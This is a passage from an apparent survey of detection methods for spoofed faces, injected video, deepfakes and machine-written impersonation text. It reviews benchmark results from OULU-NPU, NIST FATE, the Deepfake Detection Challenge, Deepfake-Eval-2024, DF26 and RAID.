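OULU-NPU, a 2017 dataset, contains genuine selfie videos and attacks using prints and screen replays, recorded on six phones. Each of its four tests uses conditions left out of training. The first uses a new recording environment, the second new printers and screens for the attacks, the third a new phone, and the fourth all of these at once.

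Detectors did well on all four tests before foundation models. Two detectors from 2022, LMFD-PAD and PatchSwap, had average errors between 0.6% and 3.8%. DINOFAS, which builds on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, has average errors of 1.67%, 1.87%, 0.17% and 2.92%. It clearly improves only on the third test, which uses an unfamiliar phone, so the large model mainly helps there. On the hardest test, DINOFAS missed 5% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, so some of the phones held back from training were probably much harder than others.

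### Training on three collections and testing on the fourth

The most widely used test of unfamiliar conditions combines OULU-NPU with three older collections, CASIA-FASD, Idiap Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD. Developers train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until they have tested on each collection. The cameras, lighting, backgrounds and people differ between collections, but the attacks in all four are only prints and screen replays.

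The table gives the mean of the four average errors, in percent. Many developers also train on CelebA-Spoof, a much larger collection, and the last column shows those results.

| Detector | Year | Pre-trained foundation model | Three collections | With CelebA-Spoof added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG | 2019 | none | 23.07 | |
| SSDG-R | 2020 | none | 11.29 | |
| SSAN-R | 2022 | none | 9.82 | |
| FLIP | 2023 | CLIP | | 3.01 |
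| GAC-FAS | 2024 | none | 6.52 | |
| I-FAS | 2025 | CLIP and a language model | | 1.33 |
| DINOFAS | 2026 | DINOv3 | 9.09 | |
| CP-JEPA | 2026 | CLIP | 3.74 | 2.35 |
| CPG-PAD | 2026 | CLIP | 2.08 | 1.19 |

The error fell by about nine tenths between 2019 and 2026. Foundation models account for much of this, but some help more than others. DINOFAS does worse than GAC-FAS, which uses no foundation model, while the best results come from detectors built on CLIP. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pre-trained models under identical training. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 for a small model trained on labelled pictures to 0.96 for a version of DINOv2, with CLIP close behind. Adding patch-level training and simulating moiré patterns, print colours and camera shake in the training pictures raised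 the DINOv2 model's AUROC to 0.98 and gave an average error of 7.63%. The remaining gap to CPG-PAD suggests that a good general image model is not enough on its own.

The lowest error rates in the table somewhat understate the error an operator would see. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing CPG-PAD's threshold from the test scores, which no operator could do. With a threshold from validation data, the error rose only slightly, from 2.08% to 2.28%. Limiting missed attacks to 1% had a larger effect, because CPG-PAD then had to flag 5% of genuine faces on average, and 8% on CASIA-FASD. At the 5% rate, a bank with a million genuine logins a day would have to reject about 50,000 of them or ask those customers to try again.

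Model selection can also make a detector's reported error too low. Yusuf and colleagues didn't train CP-JEPA on the held-back collection, but they used labelled examples from it to choose which saved version of the detector to test. Their simpler comparison model, CLIP with a light adaptation, had an error of 3.97%. FoundPAD, a 2025 detector that adapts CLIP in much the same way and is of similar size, had an error of 10.62%. Other differences in training may explain part of this gap, but the gap is larger than those between most of the detectors in the table, so comparisons between papers are only approximate.

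Results get much worse with less varied training data. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, took 24 pre-trained image encoders, left them unchanged and trained only a single final layer on one collection at a time. The best encoder had an average error of 1.6% when tested on the same collection and 32% on the others. DeepPixBiS, a small network built for this task, went from 3.4% to 43.1%. When trained on the Replay-Attack collection alone, it made no errors there, but its error rates on the other collections were between 47% and 61%, no better than guessing. It had apparently learned that collection's recording set-up and almost nothing general about false faces.

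Adapting the whole model helps a lot. After training on a single collection, CP-JEPA had an average error of 11.36% on the other three, and CPG-PAD had 5.33%. But detectors transfer fairly easily between these four collections. Zhang and colleagues trained CPG-PAD on two of three collections with more varied sensors and attack types, tested it on the third, and found an average error of 9.91%. On the hardest of the three, CASIA-CeFA, the detector caught only 12% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine faces. Adding CelebA-Spoof to the training data raised the share caught to 74%, so a wider range of training examples made a far bigger difference than the detector's design.

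### A mask that no detector had seen

Testing on held-back attack types from an existing collection only approximates what happens when somebody invents a new attack. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested a new attack in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*. They ordered 28 masks from an Etsy seller who prints a person's face onto stretchy nylon that the attacker pulls over their head. The masks are cheap, and anybody with a photo of the victim can order one.

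Twenty-five people wore the masks in front of an iPhone 11 Pro, either over the face or on the back of the head, and the team also put the masks on mannequins. This produced 51,218 attack images, which the team compared with 3,760 genuine images of 100 people. They then ran five published detectors without retraining them. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different set of three older collections, and the table shows the mean equal error rate (EER) of the four versions as a percentage.

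| Detector | Worn over the face | Worn on the back of the head | Mannequin, front | Mannequin, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-PAD | 1.95 | 6.28 | 6.66 | 6.23 |
| DGUA | 3.39 | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.39 |
| FLIP | 9.07 | 5.89 | 15.67 | 14.87 |
| LMFD-PAD | 12.57 | 9.19 | 12.51 | 11.12 |
| GAC-FAS | 17.41 | 28.40 | 20.00 | 20.18 |

Two of the five detectors worked well on a material they had not been trained on, so a new attack doesn't necessarily defeat every existing detector. Printing on nylon blurs the face and removes fine detail. Older prints have similar flaws, so a detector that had learned to recognize them there could also recognize them in nylon prints.

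But scores on the standard benchmark did not predict which detectors would cope with nylon masks. On the three-of-four test, FLIP had an average error of 3.01%, GAC-FAS 6.52% and CF-PAD 11.57%. On nylon masks, CF-PAD did best of the three and GAC-FAS did worst, so a bank that chose by benchmark score would have passed over the best detector for these masks. The comparison isn't exact, because the training collections differed.

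Performance also depended on which data a detector happened to be trained on. For masks worn over the face, the standard deviation across GAC-FAS's four versions was 20.82 points, larger than the mean. Some versions must have worked reasonably well and at least one must have failed badly, though all used the same method. An operator who buys one trained detector can't tell from the method's average which kind they have.

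The experiment tested only whether detectors flagged the masks. To get into an account, the attacker also needs the mask to match the victim's face, and a mask on the back of someone's head may not match.

### NIST's evaluation of commercial software

Researchers test academic detectors on public collections, which anyone can study in advance. The US standards institute NIST instead used private images to test software from companies and research groups. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) covers 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The algorithms had to work from ordinary photos and videos alone. NIST did not test depth cameras, near-infrared light, changing illumination or checks that ask the user to respond, so the results are a lower bound on what a full commercial product might do.

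The evaluation had two tasks. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to take them for somebody else, for example to get into a bank account. In evasion, the attacker wants to avoid recognition, for example at the door of a casino. According to a press release from the biometrics company Aware, NIST tested all 82 algorithms on impersonation and 27 of them on evasion as well. The impersonation task covered five types of attack and the evasion task nine, and NIST reported results for each type separately.

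Accuracy varied widely between algorithms and types of attack. Several developers' algorithms detected photo prints, screen replays, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks well. Other types produced high error rates with every algorithm. NIST had made the nature of all the attacks public, so developers could have prepared for them. The remaining failures are therefore a bad sign for detecting attacks that aren't announced in advance.

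Vendors have published some of the numbers that favour them. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that ID R&D's algorithm had a miss rate near zero on prints and screen replays. On realistic silicone masks, only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. That figure comes from an announcement by Alice, one of the three, which treats 5% as the limit for use in a real product. By that limit, detecting these masks was practical for very few products in 2023, even though NIST counted them among the well-detected types.

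NIST also found that combining several algorithms improved the results. Different algorithms make different mistakes, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* called this perhaps the most encouraging finding for businesses. NIST does not seem to have published a later edition, so there is no official measurement of how much the foundation models of the past three years have improved commercial software.

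### When nothing is in front of the lens

All of these tests depend on a camera having photographed the false face, which does not happen in an injection attack. A face-check app gets camera images through the phone or computer's operating system. The attacker can install a virtual camera, a program that appears to the app as a camera but supplies frames from a video file or a live face-swapping tool. Other attackers run the app on an emulated phone, alter the app so that it reads from a file, or replace the video on its way to the server.

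Injected frames carry none of the traces of a print, screen or mask. If the attacker injects a genuine recording of the victim, the skin, depth and pulse are real, so a detector trained on prints and masks would be right to find nothing wrong with the picture. Such a detector was not built to determine whether a generator made the face, which is the job of deepfake detectors, or whether the frames came from a real camera at that moment, which random challenges and checks on the device are meant to test.

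Figures on how often injection attacks happen come mostly from companies that sell protection against them. In February 2024 the research firm Gartner said presentation attacks were still the most common kind, but injection attacks had risen by 200% in 2023. iProov reported that attacks through virtual cameras rose by 2,665% in 2024 and face swaps by 300%. Percentages that large usually mean the starting number was small, and a vendor can count only the attempts it notices. Injection attacks are probably rising, but these figures don't show what share of all attacks they make up. In a 2023 announcement, Alice put prints, replays and silicone masks together at 98% of attempts, but that count may well leave out injection.

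ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks presented to the capture device, so a certificate under it doesn't show whether a product resists injection attacks. The European standards body CEN published a specification for those, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. It distinguishes the false content, such as a recorded video or a face swap, from the method of injecting it, such as a virtual camera or an emulator. Laboratories test combinations of the two and check that the system still accepts genuine users. The specification doesn't cover presentation attacks, so a product needs both kinds of test. ISO and IEC have been developing an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456.

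How long a test result stays useful depends partly on whether the product detected the fake face or the method used to deliver it. A virtual camera in 2026 works much as one did in 2024, but the face swap it carries may be far better. A product that passed by recognising the laboratory's face swaps could therefore fail against the next generator. One that passed by recognising the virtual camera would be unaffected by a better face swap, though it would still have to keep up with new ways of hiding the camera.

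Physical attacks change much more slowly. Prints and screens from 2012 are still in the standard benchmark because fraudsters still use these methods, and the nylon mask of 2025 is an old kind of attack made with a new material. Each attempt also takes some effort, since somebody has to obtain a photo, make or order the object and hold it in front of a camera. With injection, one person can run a script that sends a different face to each of a thousand accounts.

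Detectors are also easier to update against physical attacks. When a new mask appears on Etsy, a developer can order it, photograph it and retrain the detector. Manasa and colleagues said they would publicly release their nylon mask images, which would save other developers from buying and photographing those masks. But a developer who catches an injected face swap may have only a few frames of video from a generator they can't identify or buy.

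## Detecting deepfake images and video of faces

Checks for prints, screens and masks don't help against an injected face swap or a faked clip on social media, so a detector has to find traces that the generator left in the picture. Researchers have trained most of these detectors on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 altered ones, but the fakes now in circulation come from very different software.

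### How the fakes are made and what they leave behind

A face swap puts the victim's face onto another person in existing footage. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the most popular programs of the time worked. One network, the encoder, learns to reduce pictures of two people to a compact description of things like pose and lighting. A separate network for each person, the decoder, learns to turn that description back into the person's face. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of person A and passes the result to person B's decoder, which draws B's face in A's pose. Training the networks for one pair of people took about a day on one graphics processor.

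The program then pastes the new face into the original frame and blends the edges. Skin tone, sharpness and noise can differ on either side of the seam. Some programs paste the face only as far as the eyebrows, so the original eyebrows can show as a second pair. If the program aligns the face a little differently in each frame, the face jitters.

Lip-sync tools change less of the picture because they keep a genuine video of the victim and redraw the mouth to fit new words. A talking avatar needs only a photo of the victim and a sound recording, from which the software generates lip movements and often expressions and head movements. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from face reenactment, in which another person's filmed movements drive the victim's face. Avatar and reenactment tools often generate the whole frame, so there may be no seam between real and generated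 areas to detect.

The newest kind of deepfake is fully generated video, in which a model produces the person, the room and the movement from a written description, sometimes starting from one real frame. A detector that looks for differences between a face and its surroundings can't rely on such differences here, because the same model generated both.

Generators can also leave frequency patterns. Many build a small picture and enlarge it in steps, and each enlargement creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. People don't notice these, but software can detect them by measuring how much repeating detail the picture has at each scale. Compression tends to discard the finest detail first. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the best detector's AUROC fell from 0.83 on the original videos to 0.70 on heavily compressed ones.

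When a video has sound, a detector can check whether the lips match it. For instance, the lips have to close for a "p" or a "b", and lip-sync tools sometimes get this slightly wrong. *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a detector, AVF, that learns from genuine videos how sound and picture normally line up, then flags videos that don't fit that pattern. Dubbed films don't fit it either, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

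Generator developers can remove a trace once they know about it. Abnormal blinking was one of the first cues researchers used. Early face swaps hardly blinked because the software had learned from published photos, which seldom show people with their eyes shut. Developers only had to add pictures of closed eyes to the training data, and the cue soon stopped being useful.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

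Facebook, now Meta, and several partners ran the first large public contest for deepfake video detectors from December 2019 to March 2020. The prizes totalled $1 million, and 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The organisers filmed 3,426 paid actors and made more than 100,000 fakes from the footage, mostly encoder-decoder face swaps. Entrants could check their progress on a public leaderboard based on 4,000 clips, but a hidden test of 10,000 clips decided the prizes. Half of the hidden clips came from the organisers' own footage, with new actors, and the other half came from the internet. Both tests were half genuine and half fake.

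The best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). The winning model on the hidden test, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18% accurate and had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. A team that chose the top model on the public leaderboard would therefore have missed the one that was most accurate on unfamiliar videos.

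The internet clips caused nearly all of the difficulty. The contest scored models by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives every clip a 50% chance of being fake scores 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the organisers' clips, although these had new actors and many had distortions such as noise or a cartoon dog's nose over the face. On the internet clips it scored 0.66, barely better than guessing.

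Log loss makes the result look slightly worse than it was. The best AUROC on the internet clips was 0.73, so the models ranked fakes as more suspicious than genuine videos more often than not. Their probabilities were badly calibrated, much like the scores of the ASVspoof 5 team whose detector gave every clip the same verdict. But rescaling the scores can't raise an AUROC, and 0.73 is too low for a detector that has to work on its own.

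### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors only on media that people had actually come across. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit detection service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to everyone that September. Users uploaded files, pasted links or tagged the service's bot on X. The team added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated in Community Notes. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It is probably harder to classify than a random sample of online fakes, because people tended to submit things they couldn't judge themselves.

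Seven people labelled the material by looking for original sources and fact-checks and by examining the media for signs such as lips that didn't quite match the words. They left out anything they couldn't settle, which removed some of the hardest cases. When the team leader checked a tenth of the labels, 7% to 9% differed, mostly because one person had said "unknown". Chandra and colleagues concluded that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy.

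They tested three open-source detectors for each medium, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). They fine-tuned on 60% of the collection and tested on the other 40%. The table gives AUROCs.

| Medium | Detector | On its original test data | On Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
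| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match their table, but the video results there give a fall of about 41%, so 50% is probably too high. The paper also gives two results for NPR after fine-tuning, 0.55 and 0.73, and the lower one fits its reported average improvement for images. Either way, eight of the nine detectors performed close to chance before fine-tuning.

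Fine-tuning greatly improved the audio detectors and helped two of the video ones. Afterwards, the best accuracy was 86% for audio and 75% for video. The training and test data came from the same sources in the same year, so these gains show how well a detector can do when it has recent examples of the fakes it will face. They are weak evidence of how the detectors would do on fakes from 2025.

The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, including Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop and Sensity AI, in the versions available in December 2024. The contracts didn't allow the team to say which model got which result. The best audio detector was 89% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93. One image detector was 86% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.88, and another was 82% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.90. The best video detector was 78% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.79, and missed 23% of the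 fakes. The next two video detectors were 66% and 59% accurate. Labelling every video genuine would have been about 53% accurate.

The audio result makes the commercial detectors look somewhat better than they are, because they helped determine some of the labels they were tested against. When the labellers couldn't trace a suspicious clip to a source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors rated it more than 80% likely to be fake and there was some other sign of fakery.

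Some errors had clear causes. Before fine-tuning, two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. Fine-tuning cut that gap to 5%. It helped much less with videos in which only some faces were fake, and the gap for videos with altered objects, places or bodies grew from 17% to 35%. Background music, which anyone can add to a clip, lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned audio detectors by 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes.

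### A simple detector catches up with the commercial ones

UFD's poor result for images came largely from how Chandra and colleagues had trained it. UFD takes a large pre-trained image model and adds one small layer that decides between real and fake. In their test it classified every picture as fake, for an accuracy of 63%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took the same approach with the same split of the data, but they adjusted the whole model instead of only the last layer, and in much smaller steps. Their two best detectors were 81% accurate, compared with 82% for the commercial image detector with the highest AUROC.

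The size of the adjustments mattered a lot. One of their models reached 64% on the validation images with large adjustments and 85% with small ones, although these figures are rough because there were only 116 validation images. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, that detectors' results often depend more on details like these than on the basic design. A low score in a comparison can therefore mean that a reasonable detector was trained badly.

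The comparison with the commercial products isn't quite fair, because Castaneda and colleagues trained on 1,161 images from the collection, while the products' makers had not seen any of it. Still, three graduate students using public models came within a point of a paid product. This supports Chandra and colleagues' suggestion that the commercial advantage comes mainly from better training data. A company that stopped collecting new fakes would probably lose that advantage quickly.

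### Why a detector can score 99% at home and fail elsewhere

A detector learns to separate real files from fake ones, and it can use any difference between the two groups. Some differences come from the generator, and others are accidents of how the dataset was assembled. Researchers call a detector's reliance on the accidental differences "shortcut learning".

FakeAVCeleb, a widely used dataset from 2021, has one of the best-documented shortcuts. It contains 500 genuine celebrity videos and more than 19,000 fakes, in which the pictures, the sound or both are fake. A team led by Boldisor noticed that videos with both fake pictures and fake sound started with several milliseconds of silence that the genuine ones lacked. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports the same silence in every type of fake that includes fake sound. Detectors trained on labelled examples learned to use this silence to identify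 fakes.

A program that only checked for silence at the start would do well on those fakes and on the part of FakeAVCeleb that developers hold back for testing, because the same software made both sets. It would be useless outside the collection, because a forger could defeat it by trimming the start of the file, and it would flag genuine recordings that happened to begin with a pause. A detector can therefore score 99% on unseen clips from its own collection without having learned anything about fakes in general.

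Silence is easy to cut once someone notices it, but a dataset can have many such accidental differences. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) reports a strong link between file size and the real or fake label in the data of the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge. FakeAVCeleb has a similar pattern. File size depends on things like video length and compression, which can differ between real and fake clips for reasons unrelated to faces.

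One remedy is to train detectors only on genuine videos, so that they can't learn incidental features of the fakes. Detectors trained this way did not use the silence in FakeAVCeleb, but they were not reliable on other datasets. AVF, which looks for sound and picture that are out of sync, had an AUROC of 0.945 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.58 on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

### Newer fakes, and people as a yardstick

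Celeb-DF++ tests whether detectors can recognise kinds of fake that they weren't trained on. It adds fakes from 21 more tools to an older face-swap collection, for a total of 53,196 fakes and 590 genuine YouTube videos of 59 celebrities. The 24 detectors that Li and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the older collection and 0.74 on the new one. Some of the detectors that scored highest on the older collection dropped the most, including one that went from 0.96 to 0.75.

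Li and colleagues then trained eight detectors on face swaps from a single tool and tested them on the other 21 tools. The best detector, Effort, had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99 on other face swaps, but 0.55 on EchoMimic and 0.49 on SadTalker, two of the talking-face tools, which animate a photo of the victim. Effort had evidently learned something general about swapped faces that didn't help it detect animated photos.

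*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten detectors from 2018 to 2023 with people. The researchers made fakes with tools published between 2021 and 2024, and 271 participants each rated 20 silent five-second clips on a scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera". The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, compared with 0.93 for people. On clips from one diffusion-based tool, AniFaceDiff, every detector was close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.56, while people scored 0.99.

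The 0.93 overstates what one person can do, because Hasan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each clip. With 271 people and 320 clips, that makes about 17 ratings per clip. People were also reluctant to call a clip fake. On the newest group of fakes, from four tools including Microsoft's VASA-1, their verdicts caught only 47.5%, although they never called a genuine clip fake. Their ratings still separated these fakes from the genuine clips, with an AUROC of 0.91, but many fakes looked just convincing enough to be judged genuine.

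In Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian's *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (2026), 200 people did better than 95 detectors on DF40, a standard collection of deepfakes made with 40 generation methods. The gap was larger on everyday videos filmed on phones.

People lose this advantage on the latest generators. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026 to generate 2,420 clips of a single person speaking, matched to 271 genuine clips. They eliminated many possible shortcuts by cutting every clip to five seconds at the same resolution, excluding any with on-screen text and removing the sound. About 118 student volunteers recognised 76% of the genuine clips and 52.6% of the fakes. The same volunteers recognised 74.5% of the fakes in Celeb-DF++. Results are similar for still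 images. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, reports that people spot fakes from modern models about half the time.

Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70 on DF26, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++. The table shows results for some of the generators. GenD-PE was the best overall, and Effort led on Celeb-DF++ in Li and colleagues' test.

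| Generator | GenD-PE (AUROC) | Effort (AUROC) | Fakes that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 77% |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 58% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 75% |
| Wan 2.2, from a genuine first frame | 0.66 | 0.62 | 34% |
| LTX 2.3, from a genuine first frame | 0.82 | 0.62 | 25% |

People called 25% of the LTX 2.3 videos fake, but they also called 24% of the genuine clips fake, so they couldn't tell the two apart. GenD-PE did fairly well on the same videos, so it must have used traces that people can't see. People did better than GenD-PE on Grok Imagine's videos, catching three quarters of the fakes. Since people and detectors make different mistakes, combining them should help, and Postiglione and colleagues found that it did.

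Effort's AUROC of 0.14 on Grok Imagine is much worse than guessing. It rated a fake as less suspicious than a genuine clip about 86% of the time, so reversing its verdicts would have made it a good detector for that generator. One possible reason for the reversed ranking is that the genuine clips came from the web and carried marks of earlier editing and compression that resembled flaws in the fakes Effort was trained on.

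Old training data explains much of the failure. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on videos of official statements, using fakes from only one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, though its training data included no fakes from either, but stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Retraining on fakes from Wan 2.2 instead left the average across generators almost unchanged, and using fakes from LTX 2.3 lowered it. A developer can't easily know in advance which new generator will provide the most useful examples.

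The tests by Li, Hasan and Shykula and their colleagues covered only academic detectors trained on older fakes. The results are strong evidence against durable detection, in which a detector keeps working for years without updates. They don't show how well a commercial video detector would do if its maker retrained it every few weeks. The best public figure for commercial video detectors is still 78% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024, which tested products that are now two years old on fakes made before any of the DF26 generators existed.

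## Detecting machine-written text in someone else's name

Detectors for text have a better record than detectors for video. The best commercial ones catch nearly all plainly prompted AI writing in English passages of several hundred words, and they flag almost no human writing. But they only check whether a machine wrote the words, and someone who gets an email in their chief financial officer's name needs to know whether the officer sent it.

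### Two questions about one message

The table shows what a perfect detector of machine-written text would do with four kinds of message.

| Sender | Typed by hand | Written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person named | passes, correctly | flagged, though the message is genuine |
| An impostor | passes, though the message is false | flagged, correctly |

The detector is wrong about impersonation in two of the four cases, although it has made no mistake about the text.

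People impersonated others in writing long before AI. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) cites several murders in which the killer wrote messages as the victim. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in 2012 and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

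Genuine senders often use AI. An executive who asks a chatbot to tidy up a payment instruction is still the source of that instruction. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) logged every edit as 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most with a language model's help. Detectors often worked well under one definition of "AI-generated" and badly under others. One definition that Dycke and colleagues propose compares a text with the same person's other writing, which comes closest to what a victim of impersonation needs to know.

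Detectors have trouble when light AI help is acceptable. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested four detectors on student essays with eight levels of AI involvement. The best one separated untouched human essays from fully generated ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When the researchers also accepted students' own essays that an AI had polished or rewritten, the detectors caught a much smaller share of the unacceptable essays at a 5% false alarm rate, often close to zero. A company whose staff polish their emails with AI would face the same difficulty in detecting impersonation.

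### Scoring text by its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The oldest family of detectors runs a suspect text through such a model and measures how predictable the words are, since AI tends to pick likely words and people choose unlikely ones more often. The usual measure is perplexity. Suppose a model is given the word "Please" and assigns these invented probabilities to the words that follow:

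| Message | Probability of each later word | Surprise in bits | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please send the payment today | 1/4, 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Please send the dosh pronto | 1/4, 1/2, 1/1024, 1/128 | 2, 1, 10, 7 | 5 | 32 |

A word with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds a bit. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A detector with a threshold of 10 would flag the first message and pass the second, even though the first is exactly what a busy finance director would type.

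DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Another model changes a few words at a time to make many variants, and DetectGPT measures each one's surprise, or how improbable it is under a language model. Text written by a language model tends to sit near a peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. Changes to human writing can push the probability either way. If a message averaged 2 bits of surprise and its variants averaged 3.5, the gap would point to AI. If another message averaged 5 bits and its variants averaged 4.9, the comparison would show no sign of AI. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the variants with a calculation on each word's probability in its context, which takes much less computing.

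An AI told to write about something odd will use words that look improbable to a detector that doesn't have the instruction. Binoculars corrects for this by using two related models. It divides the text's surprise under the first model by the average surprise expected under that model if the second model chose the words. If an odd subject raises the text's surprise to 5 bits and the expected surprise to 6, the ratio is 0.83, which is low enough to suggest AI even though the text is surprising. If a person's text has 5 bits of surprise where 4 are expected, the ratio is 1.25. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version as the two models.

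None of these methods needs labelled examples of AI writing, but they work best when the generator resembles the model used for scoring. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.55 on text from Claude, close to guessing, and at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

### Trained classifiers and their record

The best commercial detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled human and AI text. Pangram's developers train theirs on human texts and closely matched AI texts, then repeatedly retrain it on the hardest examples. Close matching removes many of the accidental differences between the two kinds of text. Video detectors that relied on such differences scored 99% on their own datasets but failed elsewhere.

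Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *RAID* that unfamiliar models, changes in how a model picks its words, and simple disguises easily fooled detectors of AI-written text. They tested 12 detectors on a benchmark of more than six million AI texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing and 11 ways of disguising a text. Many vendors advertised 99% accuracy at the time.

A contest on the same benchmark soon produced much better scores. The two best teams, Pangram and Leidos, reached 99.3% on ordinary texts and 97.7% on disguised ones, according to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025). But the contest tested whether one detector could learn a large set of known models, subjects and disguises, and did not include the unseen attacks that had caused problems earlier.

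Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on text from generators that were new at the time. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had each of four language models write a matching set. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed between 0.3% and 2.9%. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An open detector trained on GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged 95% of the human passages.

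Originality.ai's misses came mostly from the choice of threshold. When Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each kind of writing, the detector missed less than 5% of the passages in every category. An operator who doesn't know what kind of writing a text is can't choose the threshold this way.

They also compared the detectors under a cap on false alarms, setting each detector's threshold to keep the share of human writing it flagged within a limit the operator would accept. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing many more AI texts. Under the strictest cap, 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of AI texts for most of the models. However, the sample had 1,992 human passages, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.05%, and the strictest cap therefore allowed none.

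Larger samples support the low false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested a newer version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. Pangram 4 was weaker in other languages, where it caught 71% of the AI texts in a benchmark, compared with 36% for the open detector.

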